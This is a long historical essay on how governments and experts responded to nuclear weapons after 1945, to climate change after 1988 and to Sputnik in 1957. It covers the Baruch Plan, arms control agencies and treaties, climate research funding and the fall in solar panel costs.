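Virologists, drug companies and methods for testing vaccines all existed before COVID-19 appeared, but no profession studied nuclear war or how to limit nuclear weapons when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The first response still came within months, mostly from physicists who had built the bomb and officials who had supervised them, but a working theory of arms control took about fifteen years to develop.

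| Step | Date | Time after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| First issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | December 1945 | 4 months |
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | March 1946 | 7 months |
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 10 months |
| Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 12 months |
| First Pugwash conference | July 1957 | 12 years |
| US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | September 1961 | 16 years |
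| Hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty | June and August 1963 | 18 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | 27 years |

### The first year

Two months before Hiroshima, a group of scientists in Chicago warned the US government of a costly nuclear arms race. The group went on to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which tried to educate the public (Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). Many of the group's members also helped set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied in Washington.

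This response was less sudden than it looked to outsiders. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces proposals for controlling the bomb back to 1944, when only people inside the secret programme could discuss them. In a memorandum that July, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Baruch Plan came ten months after Hiroshima, but 23 months after Bohr's memorandum. As with the American oil spill law, specialists had drafted proposals before the event that made them politically possible.

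Ideas about strategy also appeared quickly, but they conflicted. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that "from now on" the chief purpose of the armed forces must be to avert wars. The same year, William Borden's *There Will Be No Time* argued that countries could fight and win nuclear wars by attacking each other's military bases and sparing cities. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) treats Brodie's book as a forerunner of arms control thinking, but says Brodie reached his conclusion for the wrong reasons. In 1946 nobody had the methods or the data to settle the disagreement.

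### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

The Acheson–Lilienthal report was the most ambitious proposal of the first year. It was written by a panel of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The panel thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly building bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of production. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. The United States would hand over its own bombs and factories in stages.

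The report assumed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel before giving it to power stations, so that nobody could turn it into a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible, although experts believed it was at the time.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies, demand swift punishment for violators, and remove the Security Council veto from atomic matters. Under his version, the first step was a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would not have to provide matching information.

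Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, so the abstentions ended it.

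Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Each side wanted the other to take the first risky step. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking Moscow to give up its only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium.

Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have learned a great deal about Soviet defences, and better drafting could not have removed this conflict. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival.

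Support was weak too. By mid-1946, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet government had similar motives. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to remain well ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both the uranium and the industry to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, roughly when Bush and Conant's estimate implied it would.

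Some of the effort also went to the wrong issues. Baruch focused mainly on the veto, although other countries could have gone to war against a violator whatever the Security Council decided. American scientists spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy at home. They largely won, and the Atomic Energy Act created a civilian commission, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the campaign left the scientists less time to examine the plans for international control.

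Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on American records, and we cannot tell from one failed negotiation which cause mattered most. The conflict over inspection is probably the best explanation for the failure, because it came up again in later talks under different leaders. The arms agreements that succeeded generally avoided it.

### Fifteen years to a working theory

Much of the early work on strategy took place at RAND, a California research institute funded by the Air Force. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to build overseas bomber bases cheaply. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician there, decided that cost was only part of the problem, because Soviet bombers could easily reach bases close to the Soviet Union.

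His team compared several ways of basing the bombers. For each, they estimated the total cost of destroying a given set of targets, including the cost of bombers lost on the ground in a surprise attack. Their 1954 report, R-266, recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for short refuelling stops. The Air Force adopted much of this, but its bomber command was already trying to rely less on overseas bases, so it is uncertain how much RAND influenced the change.

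The study had a larger effect on how strategists thought. A country deters an attack with the weapons that would survive it, so a hundred well-protected bombers may be a stronger deterrent than a thousand on exposed airfields. A second report, R-290, dealt with the vulnerability of missiles. The writer Fred Kaplan, whom Adler quotes, called vulnerability the "virtual obsession" of strategic analysis.

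This way of thinking gave enemies a reason to cooperate. If neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to launch quickly for fear of losing its forces. Each side is therefore safer if its opponent's weapons are hard to destroy. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied bargaining, developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

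Physicists reached similar conclusions through work on defence studies. In the early 1950s, at least twenty of them worked on a study that judged air defence against Soviet bombers feasible. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later advised President Kennedy, directed the staff of another defence study in 1957 and became convinced that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a nuclear war. Several of these scientists later sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, where they could raise such doubts directly with the president.

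Scientists also needed a way to talk to their Soviet counterparts. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others published a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Beard and Bronson credit these meetings with vital background work for several treaties, including the 1963 test ban. That is plausible, but private conversations leave little evidence of who persuaded whom.

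In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought physicists, economists, lawyers and others together near Boston to study arms control. Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) grew out of this work. They defined arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies. Its aims were to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Cutting the number of weapons was only one way to do this, and it could make matters worse if the few weapons each side had left were easy to destroy. An agreement could also be informal, with each side holding back as long as the other did.

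Since the late 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union had mostly exchanged calls for "general and complete disarmament" that neither expected to carry out. Schelling and Halperin proposed smaller steps that two governments could take while remaining enemies.

More money in 1946 might have produced this theory somewhat sooner, but probably not by much. Strategists had little reason to analyse a balance between two nuclear forces before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and long-range missiles, which made surprise attack far more dangerous, arrived only in the late 1950s. Secrecy also slowed the work, because few people outside the government could read studies such as R-266. The field had to bring together economists, physicists and historians who had no shared training. The need to finish one stage of work before starting the next (serial depth) may have mattered as much as funding.

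### A small agency, and the Cuban Missile Crisis

In September 1961, Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which was to turn such ideas into policy. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, had warned Congress that the agency might become a "bureau of beatniks", according to *ACDA*, a history by Krepon, who once worked there. To reassure sceptics, Kennedy appointed William Foster, a well-known Republican, to run the agency.

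A year later, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

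The crisis sped up both measures, but Schelling and others had already proposed a direct line. Test-ban talks had been running since 1958, when Western and Soviet-bloc experts met to work out how to detect secret tests. The main dispute was over underground explosions, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The treaty did not ban underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

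However, the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been a major public concern, but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

The participants also did not know how dangerous the crisis had been. A Soviet submarine commander wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, overruled him. Beard and Bronson point out that few people knew this until 2002. Salience depends on what people know, and those who drew lessons from the crisis were unaware of much of the danger.

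### Did experts cause the 1972 treaty?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small missile-defence sites each. Agreeing to stay exposed to attack seems odd, and the reason for it came from the theory of surprise attack. Suppose a country has N missiles, an enemy's first strike destroys a fraction k of them, and the enemy's defences can stop D. The number that get through in retaliation is

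N × (1 − k) − D

If a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival's defences can stop 150, the country can land 850 as long as it has not been attacked. If the rival strikes first and destroys 85 percent of the missiles, its defences can stop all 150 that remain. Defences that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore make it tempting for the rival to strike first. They would also give the country a reason to build more missiles.

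Adler argues that American experts supplied this way of thinking. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of people with recognised expertise who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. Two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience and relied on theory. In Adler's account, the experts developed the theory, the US government selected it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to Soviet leaders. He compares this process to evolution because some ideas survive and spread while others disappear.

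One objection is that governments took up only the advice that suited them. By 1972 there were other reasons to limit missile defences, which were expensive, might not work and had provoked protests in American cities near the planned sites. President Nixon also gave his experts little control. Krepon describes how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, assigned government specialists tangential analyses while he negotiated through private channels. Even Gerard Smith, who led both ACDA and the official delegation, did not know what Kissinger was offering.

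What happened to a second piece of advice supports the objection. ACDA also warned against putting several warheads on one missile, since one such missile could threaten several of the enemy's. This advice followed from the same theory and came from much the same people. But the United States was ahead in this technology, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict it. Both countries later deployed thousands of additional warheads.

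Experts seem to have determined which options governments could see, and governments then chose among them largely according to their interests. *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial* (Adler and Haas, 1992) suggests something close to this, that cooperation may depend on states using their power to support practices that experts helped to create. Without the theory, a president who wanted to save money on missile defence could still have cancelled it. It is harder to see why he would have sought a treaty that also stopped the Soviet Union from building defences, or why Soviet leaders, who had earlier defended such systems as purely protective, would have signed it.

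### Effort on restraint and effort on weapons

Most effort on nuclear weapons went into building them. Zaidi and Dafoe put the arsenal at more than 100 bombs in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959, which implies that it doubled about every 1.5 years. It later passed 32,000, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

The 1998 book *Atomic Audit* estimated that the whole American nuclear weapons programme cost $5,481 billion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars (Brookings, *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996*). This was about 29 percent of all American military spending in those years (Issues in Science and Technology, *Nuclear Reckoning*). The warheads cost $409 billion, and the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them cost $3.2 trillion (Tyler 1999, *Atomic Accountant*).

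| | ACDA | US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | About 250 staff (1968) | More than 32,000 warheads at the peak |
| Late 1990s | About 250 staff | About 10,000 warheads |
| Yearly budget, late 1990s | $41.5 million | About $25 billion |

The 1968 staff figure comes from GAO's *Information On ACDA's Personnel And Budget Levels And Related Matters* (1983) and includes 170 permanent employees and about 80 military and foreign-service officers on loan. The later staff and budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*.

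In the late 1990s, the United States was spending about 600 times as much on its nuclear arsenal as on ACDA. At $41.5 million a year, the agency would have spent $1.5 billion over its 37 years, less than 0.03 percent of the *Atomic Audit* figure. Dismantling weapons alone cost an estimated $31 billion, according to *Physics Today*.

These ratios exaggerate the imbalance. ACDA's budget leaves out the diplomats, satellites and seismic stations that arms control also relied on. People who believe that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war would also count some of the weapons spending as effort to reduce risk. And negotiating costs much less than building submarines, so equal budgets would make no sense. Still, doubling the number of people working full-time on restraint would have cost little by comparison.

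Inexpensive work on arms control may have achieved a lot. Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson count only ten that have ever built them, including South Africa, which gave them up. They credit policy for part of the difference, including the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ACDA helped to negotiate. Kennedy's prediction is weak evidence of what would have happened without these policies, and many countries had allies to protect them or little wish for a bomb. But the treaty probably helped, because it gave countries a way to commit to not building weapons and to check on their neighbours.

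### The decline of arms control

ACDA's troubles began soon after its greatest success. It lost 20 percent of its employees after the 1972 election, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches*. Its permanent staff grew from 141 in 1973 to 199 in 1979, then fell to 146 by September 1983. By then the agency had abolished its office of operations analysis and lent most of its library to a university. GAO questioned the agency's claim that moving the library had saved $69,655.

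Head count alone misses much of the decline. The agency had about as many people in 1998 as in 1968, but its ability to fund research had fallen markedly, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. In oral history interviews published by ADST (2016), the diplomat Stephen Ledogar remembered the agency as "under attack and crippled" after the 1994 elections.

Senator Jesse Helms then made closing ACDA a condition for letting the Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration agreed, and the agency became part of the State Department on 1 April 1999. Congress had paid less attention to ACDA since the end of the Cold War (Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The agency's functions survived, and the United States joined the convention as part of the deal, but arms control officials no longer had their own agency to argue for arms control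 inside the government.

Private funding also shrank. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, for years the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field. Few other foundations paid for such work, so this one decision removed a large share of the money available to independent experts.

Arms control treaties also ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty had therefore lost much of its practical value before it expired.

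President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not commit himself. Trump called for a better treaty, and his officials want it to include China, which refuses to join. They argue that a treaty with Russia alone is out of date because Chinese forces are growing and the old limits left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia says Britain and France should be included too. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, while China may have 1,000 by 2030. The American concern is reasonable, but China has little incentive to accept limits while it is so far behind.

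On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restart high-level military talks. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, though the White House said it knew of no agreement to keep the old limits. Those six months would have ended in August. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). He expected them to take a long time because they require meticulous work by experts.

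## Climate change after 1988: research first, policy later

Climate science already had experts, methods and data when climate change became prominent in 1988, whereas nuclear strategy had no experts in 1945. The physicist John Tyndall found in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas continuously in Hawaii in 1958, and by 1988 its concentration had risen from about 315 to 350 parts per million. In 1979 a panel of American scientists under Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that changed little over the next four decades.

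Congress passed a National Climate Program Act in 1978. The act did not produce a coordinated programme because agencies could still draw up their budgets independently, according to the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010).

### The summer of 1988

On 23 June 1988, Hansen told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, 1988). He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". He also concluded that the warming was already large enough to affect the chance of summer heat waves (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

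Hansen had given similar testimony in November 1987, and few people noticed. For the next hearing, Senator Tim Wirth's staff looked for a date when Washington was likely to be hot, one of his aides later told Grist. The temperature reached 98°F (37°C) on the day of the hearing, and the news was full of reports of failing crops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Greenhouse Effect'* (1988). Ozone depletion was also in the news, so people had already heard that industrial gases could damage the whole atmosphere.

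The weather made the testimony newsworthy, but Hansen did not use it as evidence. According to a report from the day of the hearing, republished by the Associated Press (2018), he said the greenhouse effect could not be blamed for the current drought, although such droughts would become more common. Twenty years after the hearing, however, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described him as saying that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves. One hot summer added little to a century of temperature records, just as one more flood added little to what American homeowners could already learn from flood maps.

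Politicians responded quickly. Within weeks, members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to organise an international effort. A conference in Toronto that June called for a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2005. In November, governments held the first meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research instead of doing its own. Two United Nations agencies had been planning the panel since 1987, so neither Hansen nor the drought led to its creation.

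### What drew the attention of the press and Congress

Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, tested whether the factors in Kingdon's theory predicted attention to the climate. They used vector autoregression, a method for several quantities that may influence one another over time. In a simplified form, with one earlier period, the model is:

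M(t) = a₁ + b₁·M(t−1) + c₁·C(t−1) + d₁·X(t−1)

C(t) = a₂ + b₂·C(t−1) + c₂·M(t−1) + d₂·X(t−1)

M is attention in the news media, C is attention in Congress, and X stands for outside factors. The b coefficients measure how much attention sustains itself, the c coefficients measure how much media and congressional attention respond to each other, and the d coefficients measure the effect of the outside factors.

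Those factors were climate indicators, high-profile international events and new findings from climate science. For indicators, Liu and his co-authors used carbon dioxide concentration and an index of extreme weather in the United States. They found that all three kinds of factor generally raised attention, though differently in the press and in Congress.

This supports Kingdon, but the method only shows which changes tend to come first, and something outside the model could have caused both. The carbon dioxide concentration also rises a little every year, so it cannot explain a sudden jump in 1988. The result for international events is more useful because it suggests that governments and campaigners can create some of the occasions that draw attention to a slow hazard. These events are usually planned meetings, which do not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because they are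 neither sudden nor harmful.

Attention did not make climate change a leading public concern. For *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010) surveyed 833 Americans in 2007 about how much ten issues concerned them. Climate change came eighth, averaging 6.97 out of 10, well behind "the environment" at 7.80. The response rate was only 6.9 percent, counting people the interviewers never reached, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

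### How fast research grew

In *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics*, Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx (2016) counted 222,060 articles and reviews on climate change from 1980 to 2014. To find them, they first collected 29,396 papers with "climate change" or a close variant in the title. They used the most frequent keywords in these papers to choose seven search terms, such as "global warming" and "greenhouse gas", and searched titles, abstracts and keywords for them. They also searched titles and keywords for any word containing "climat", but removed papers on how organisms acclimatise.

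The number of papers per year grew tenfold between 1991 and 2010, which implies a doubling time of 5.7 years. Over the same period, the number of papers on all subjects in the database only doubled. Other searches give different rates. Haunschild and his co-authors cite one study that found a doubling time of about four years and another, covering 1951 to 1997, that found eleven years.

These data cannot show how much of the growth began with the events of 1988. The database has no abstracts from before 1991, so the count jumps that year for technical reasons, just when a response to 1988 should appear. The eleven-year doubling time, which comes from a different source, suggests the field was growing well before then. Haunschild and colleagues think the IPCC's reports may have driven the later growth, but they did not test this.

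American budgets show a shorter surge. NASA's relabelling of existing work inflated the figure for fiscal 1990, so 1991 is a better starting point. Congress provided $954 million that year, less than the $1,034 million requested but 45 percent more than the year before. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* shows funding for climate science, in 2007 dollars, rising 69 percent from $1,353 million in 1991 to a peak of $2,283 million in 1995, a rate that would double it in 5.3 years. Funding was 88 percent of the peak after five years and 76 percent after eleven. The true decline may have been larger, because NASA and another agency began to count salaries, laboratories and some additional satellites.

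The National Research Council puts 1990 funding at $2.2 billion in 2008 dollars, more than twice the amount in this series. If that figure is correct, funding fell from 1990 to 2008, with no surge in the early 1990s. But the figure is close to the 1995 peak, so the Council may have assigned it to the wrong year.

Between 1991 and 2010, US funding for climate science grew by only about half after inflation, while the number of papers published worldwide each year grew tenfold. Other countries account for part of the difference, since US authors contributed to only 37 percent of the papers published by 2012. Scientists could also write more papers using satellites and models that earlier budgets had paid for. Many of the papers came from neighbouring fields, and Haunschild and his co-authors warn that researchers in those fields tend to connect their work to climate even when it is mainly about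 something else.

### What the money paid for

In fiscal 1993, the US government spent $1,326 million on global change research, of which NASA received $921 million, or 69 percent. Research on "human interactions" received $22 million, or 1.7 percent, according to the fiscal 1994 edition of *Our Changing Planet*, the research programme's yearly budget report. Ten years later, NASA's share was still about two-thirds, based on figures in *Climate Change* (Simpson and Justus, 2005).

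Much of this money went to satellites, which take a long time to build. NASA planned to launch the first large satellite in its Earth Observing System in 1998 but did not launch it until December 1999, more than eleven years after Hansen's testimony. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that the programme "largely ignores the behavioral, economic, and ecological aspects of environmental problems". Some of the programme's planners had expected a parallel programme to do research that would help people make decisions, but the government never set one up.

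Satellites were a reasonable purchase, since nobody can measure the clouds, ice and oceans of a whole planet from the ground. They also cost far more than economists, so budget shares exaggerate the difference in the amount of work. For the same reason, closing the gap would have been cheap. Doubling research on human interactions in 1993 would have taken less than 2 percent of the programme's budget.

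In *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool looked for the same imbalance worldwide. They searched a database of 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders, worth $1.3 trillion, for terms related to climate change. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received 8.7 times as much money for climate research as the social sciences. The social science of mitigation, which studies how to get people, companies and governments to reduce emissions, received 0.12 percent of all research funding.

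The 0.12 percent is a share of research on all subjects, although people sometimes quote it as a share of climate research. The database also omits most research by companies, and a keyword search will miss relevant studies that never mention the climate, such as one on home insulation. The ninefold difference is a fairer measure of the imbalance, although it also reflects the high cost of equipment in the natural sciences.

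In the United States, most of the money later went to technology such as renewable energy, nuclear power and more efficient buildings. The table gives federal climate funding in millions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Science | Technology | Aid to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,728 | 1,675 | 218 |
| 2005 | 1,864 | 2,808 | 234 |
| 2008 | 1,864 | 6,394 | 202 |
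| 2009, with stimulus | 2,664 | 30,715 | 323 |
| 2013 | 2,463 | 5,783 | 797 |

From 2008 to 2013 the federal government spent about $77 billion on climate change, more than 75 percent of it on technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014* (2013). About a third of the total came from the economic stimulus law of February 2009. Without the stimulus, technology's share was about two-thirds. Congress passed that law to fight a recession, so the largest addition to climate funding came from a response to a different problem. People who wanted to fund clean energy had projects ready when the government needed something to spend on.

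Some of the growth came from relabelling. In the fiscal 2003 request, the government began counting nuclear energy and certain coal programmes that had existed for years, which made up 9.5 percent of the total. The figure for a single year can also differ between reports. The Congressional Research Service put technology funding for 2008 at $4,303 million in its 2008 report and at $6,394 million in its 2013 report.

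### Treaties and emissions

| Year | Step | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Governments found the IPCC | 22 |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | 38 |

These are rounded estimates from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. Emissions in 2025 were about 70 percent higher than in 1988.

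The 1992 convention set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol set them for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The protocol took effect in February 2005, so the first binding international limits came more than 16 years after Hansen's testimony. Under the Paris Agreement, nearly every country sets its own target, but there is no penalty for missing it.

Emissions grew by about 2 percent a year between Kyoto and Paris, largely because of China's industrial growth, and by less than 1 percent a year in the decade after Paris. The slowdown is weak evidence that the Paris Agreement worked, because China's growth also slowed and clean energy became much cheaper. Emissions might have risen faster without the treaties, so the continued rise does not prove that they had no effect.

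### Did research take the place of action?

Critics have long suspected that politicians funded climate research to delay limits on emissions, and the timing is consistent with this. Before the 1992 convention, George H. W. Bush's administration resisted binding limits while the research budget grew by at least 16 percent a year. In 2001 his son's administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol and announced a new research initiative on the main scientific uncertainties. But federal funding for climate science was lower in real terms in 2008 than in 2001, so the younger Bush's administration did not fund much extra research while it delayed limits.

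Defenders of the research answer that governments could not have negotiated without it. *Our Changing Planet* says the IPCC's 1990 and 1992 assessments provided the scientific and technical basis for the convention. The officials who wrote this ran the research programme and had an interest in its reputation, but the claim is plausible. Delegates needed an account of the science that rival governments would all accept, and governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

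However, the first assessment came out in 1990, before most of the new American money could have produced results. The convention therefore owed more to research from before 1988, and to an inexpensive way of summarising it, than to the surge. The surge is more likely to have influenced Kyoto, because the IPCC could draw on several years of better-funded work when it concluded in 1995 that humans were having a discernible effect on the climate.

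Other countries acted on the same science. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991. In the United States, the Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The senators objected to cost and unfairness, and better satellite data would not have changed their minds. A smaller research budget would probably not have brought earlier limits either. Research gave politicians a respectable reason to wait, but the cost of cutting emissions was the larger obstacle.

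### How solar power became cheap

Some of the most useful work on reducing that expense began fifteen years before Hansen's testimony. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Governments looked for other sources of energy. Japan started a research programme, Project Sunshine, in 1974, and American spending on energy research grew several-fold. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory bought solar panels from manufacturers in batches, tested them until they failed and tightened the requirements for the next. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, the US government cut its energy research by more than half.

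Solar panels cost roughly $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, $10 in the late 1980s and less than 20 cents by the mid-2020s, in today's money. The price therefore fell tenfold before climate change became prominent and at least fiftyfold afterward. About 90 percent of the fall in dollars came in the earlier period, but the proportional fall is more relevant here because solar power at $10 a watt was still far too expensive to compete with coal.

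Economists often describe such a decline with a learning curve:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

C is the cost once manufacturers have produced a total of Q, and C₀ is the cost at an earlier total, Q₀. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total, which makes b about 0.32. A thousandfold increase in the total is about ten doublings, so the cost would fall by nearly 90 percent.

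People buy more panels when panels get cheaper, so the curve does not show that production caused the savings. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik broke the cost of a panel down into factors such as silicon price, factory size and the share of sunlight converted to electricity. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), they found that public and private research was the most important cause of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. After 2001, larger factories became nearly as important.

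Solar panel factories could grow because governments had created demand. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed panel owners a high fixed price for their electricity for twenty years, and Chinese companies built enormous factories partly to supply the German market. German households paid for the guaranteed price through their electricity bills, while buyers everywhere benefited from cheaper panels. Many supporters of the law wanted to protect the climate, though some cared more about replacing nuclear power.

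The oil shocks led to funding for much of the early research on solar power, which made the panels Germany subsidised in 2000 much better and cheaper than they would otherwise have been. The subsidies, motivated in good part by concern about the climate, then turned solar panels from a niche product into a mass one. Without them, solar power might have remained limited to uses such as satellites and remote buildings.

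### US climate research and policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars and power stations. States and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in court.

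Research has lost less money than the administration wanted. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the people writing the next national climate assessment, which the Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires. For fiscal 2026, it proposed to cut NASA's Earth science budget by about half and to close the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. As with the foreign HIV programme, funding from Congress does not guarantee that the work continues. Many experienced staff had already left, and in December 2025 the administration announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which develops one of the main climate models.

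A July 2025 law also ends tax credits for new wind and solar projects, unless developers began building by early July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. This will slow construction, but solar power no longer depends on subsidies as it did in 2000. It made up about half of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2025.

Long climate records are more vulnerable. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request would have closed the observatory on Mauna Loa, the Hawaiian volcano where Keeling began his measurements in 1958. A later government can reopen such a site, but scientists will have no measurements from there for the years it was closed.

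## How Sputnik sent money into competition

The American government began reorganising itself within weeks of the launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957, whereas it took years to follow its climate research with much policy. Three days after the launch, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a new hydrogen warhead. On 3 November it launched a second satellite, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) explains that these launches suggested a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. On 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television.

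### The first twelve months

| Step | Date | Time after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower appoints a science adviser | 7 November 1957 | 1 month |
| The Science Advisory Committee joins the White House | 1 December 1957 | 2 months |
| The Defense Department sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | 4 months |
| Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA | 29 July 1958 | 10 months |
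| Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 11 months |
| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 12 months |

President Eisenhower could take the first two steps on his own authority. Within two weeks of the launch, he decided to appoint an adviser. He chose James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Killian's first task was to recruit a strong group of scientists, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Killian Named Special Assistant to Eisenhower* (1957). A science committee had existed since 1951, but it could reach the president only through the head of another office. Eisenhower enlarged it and moved it into the White House.

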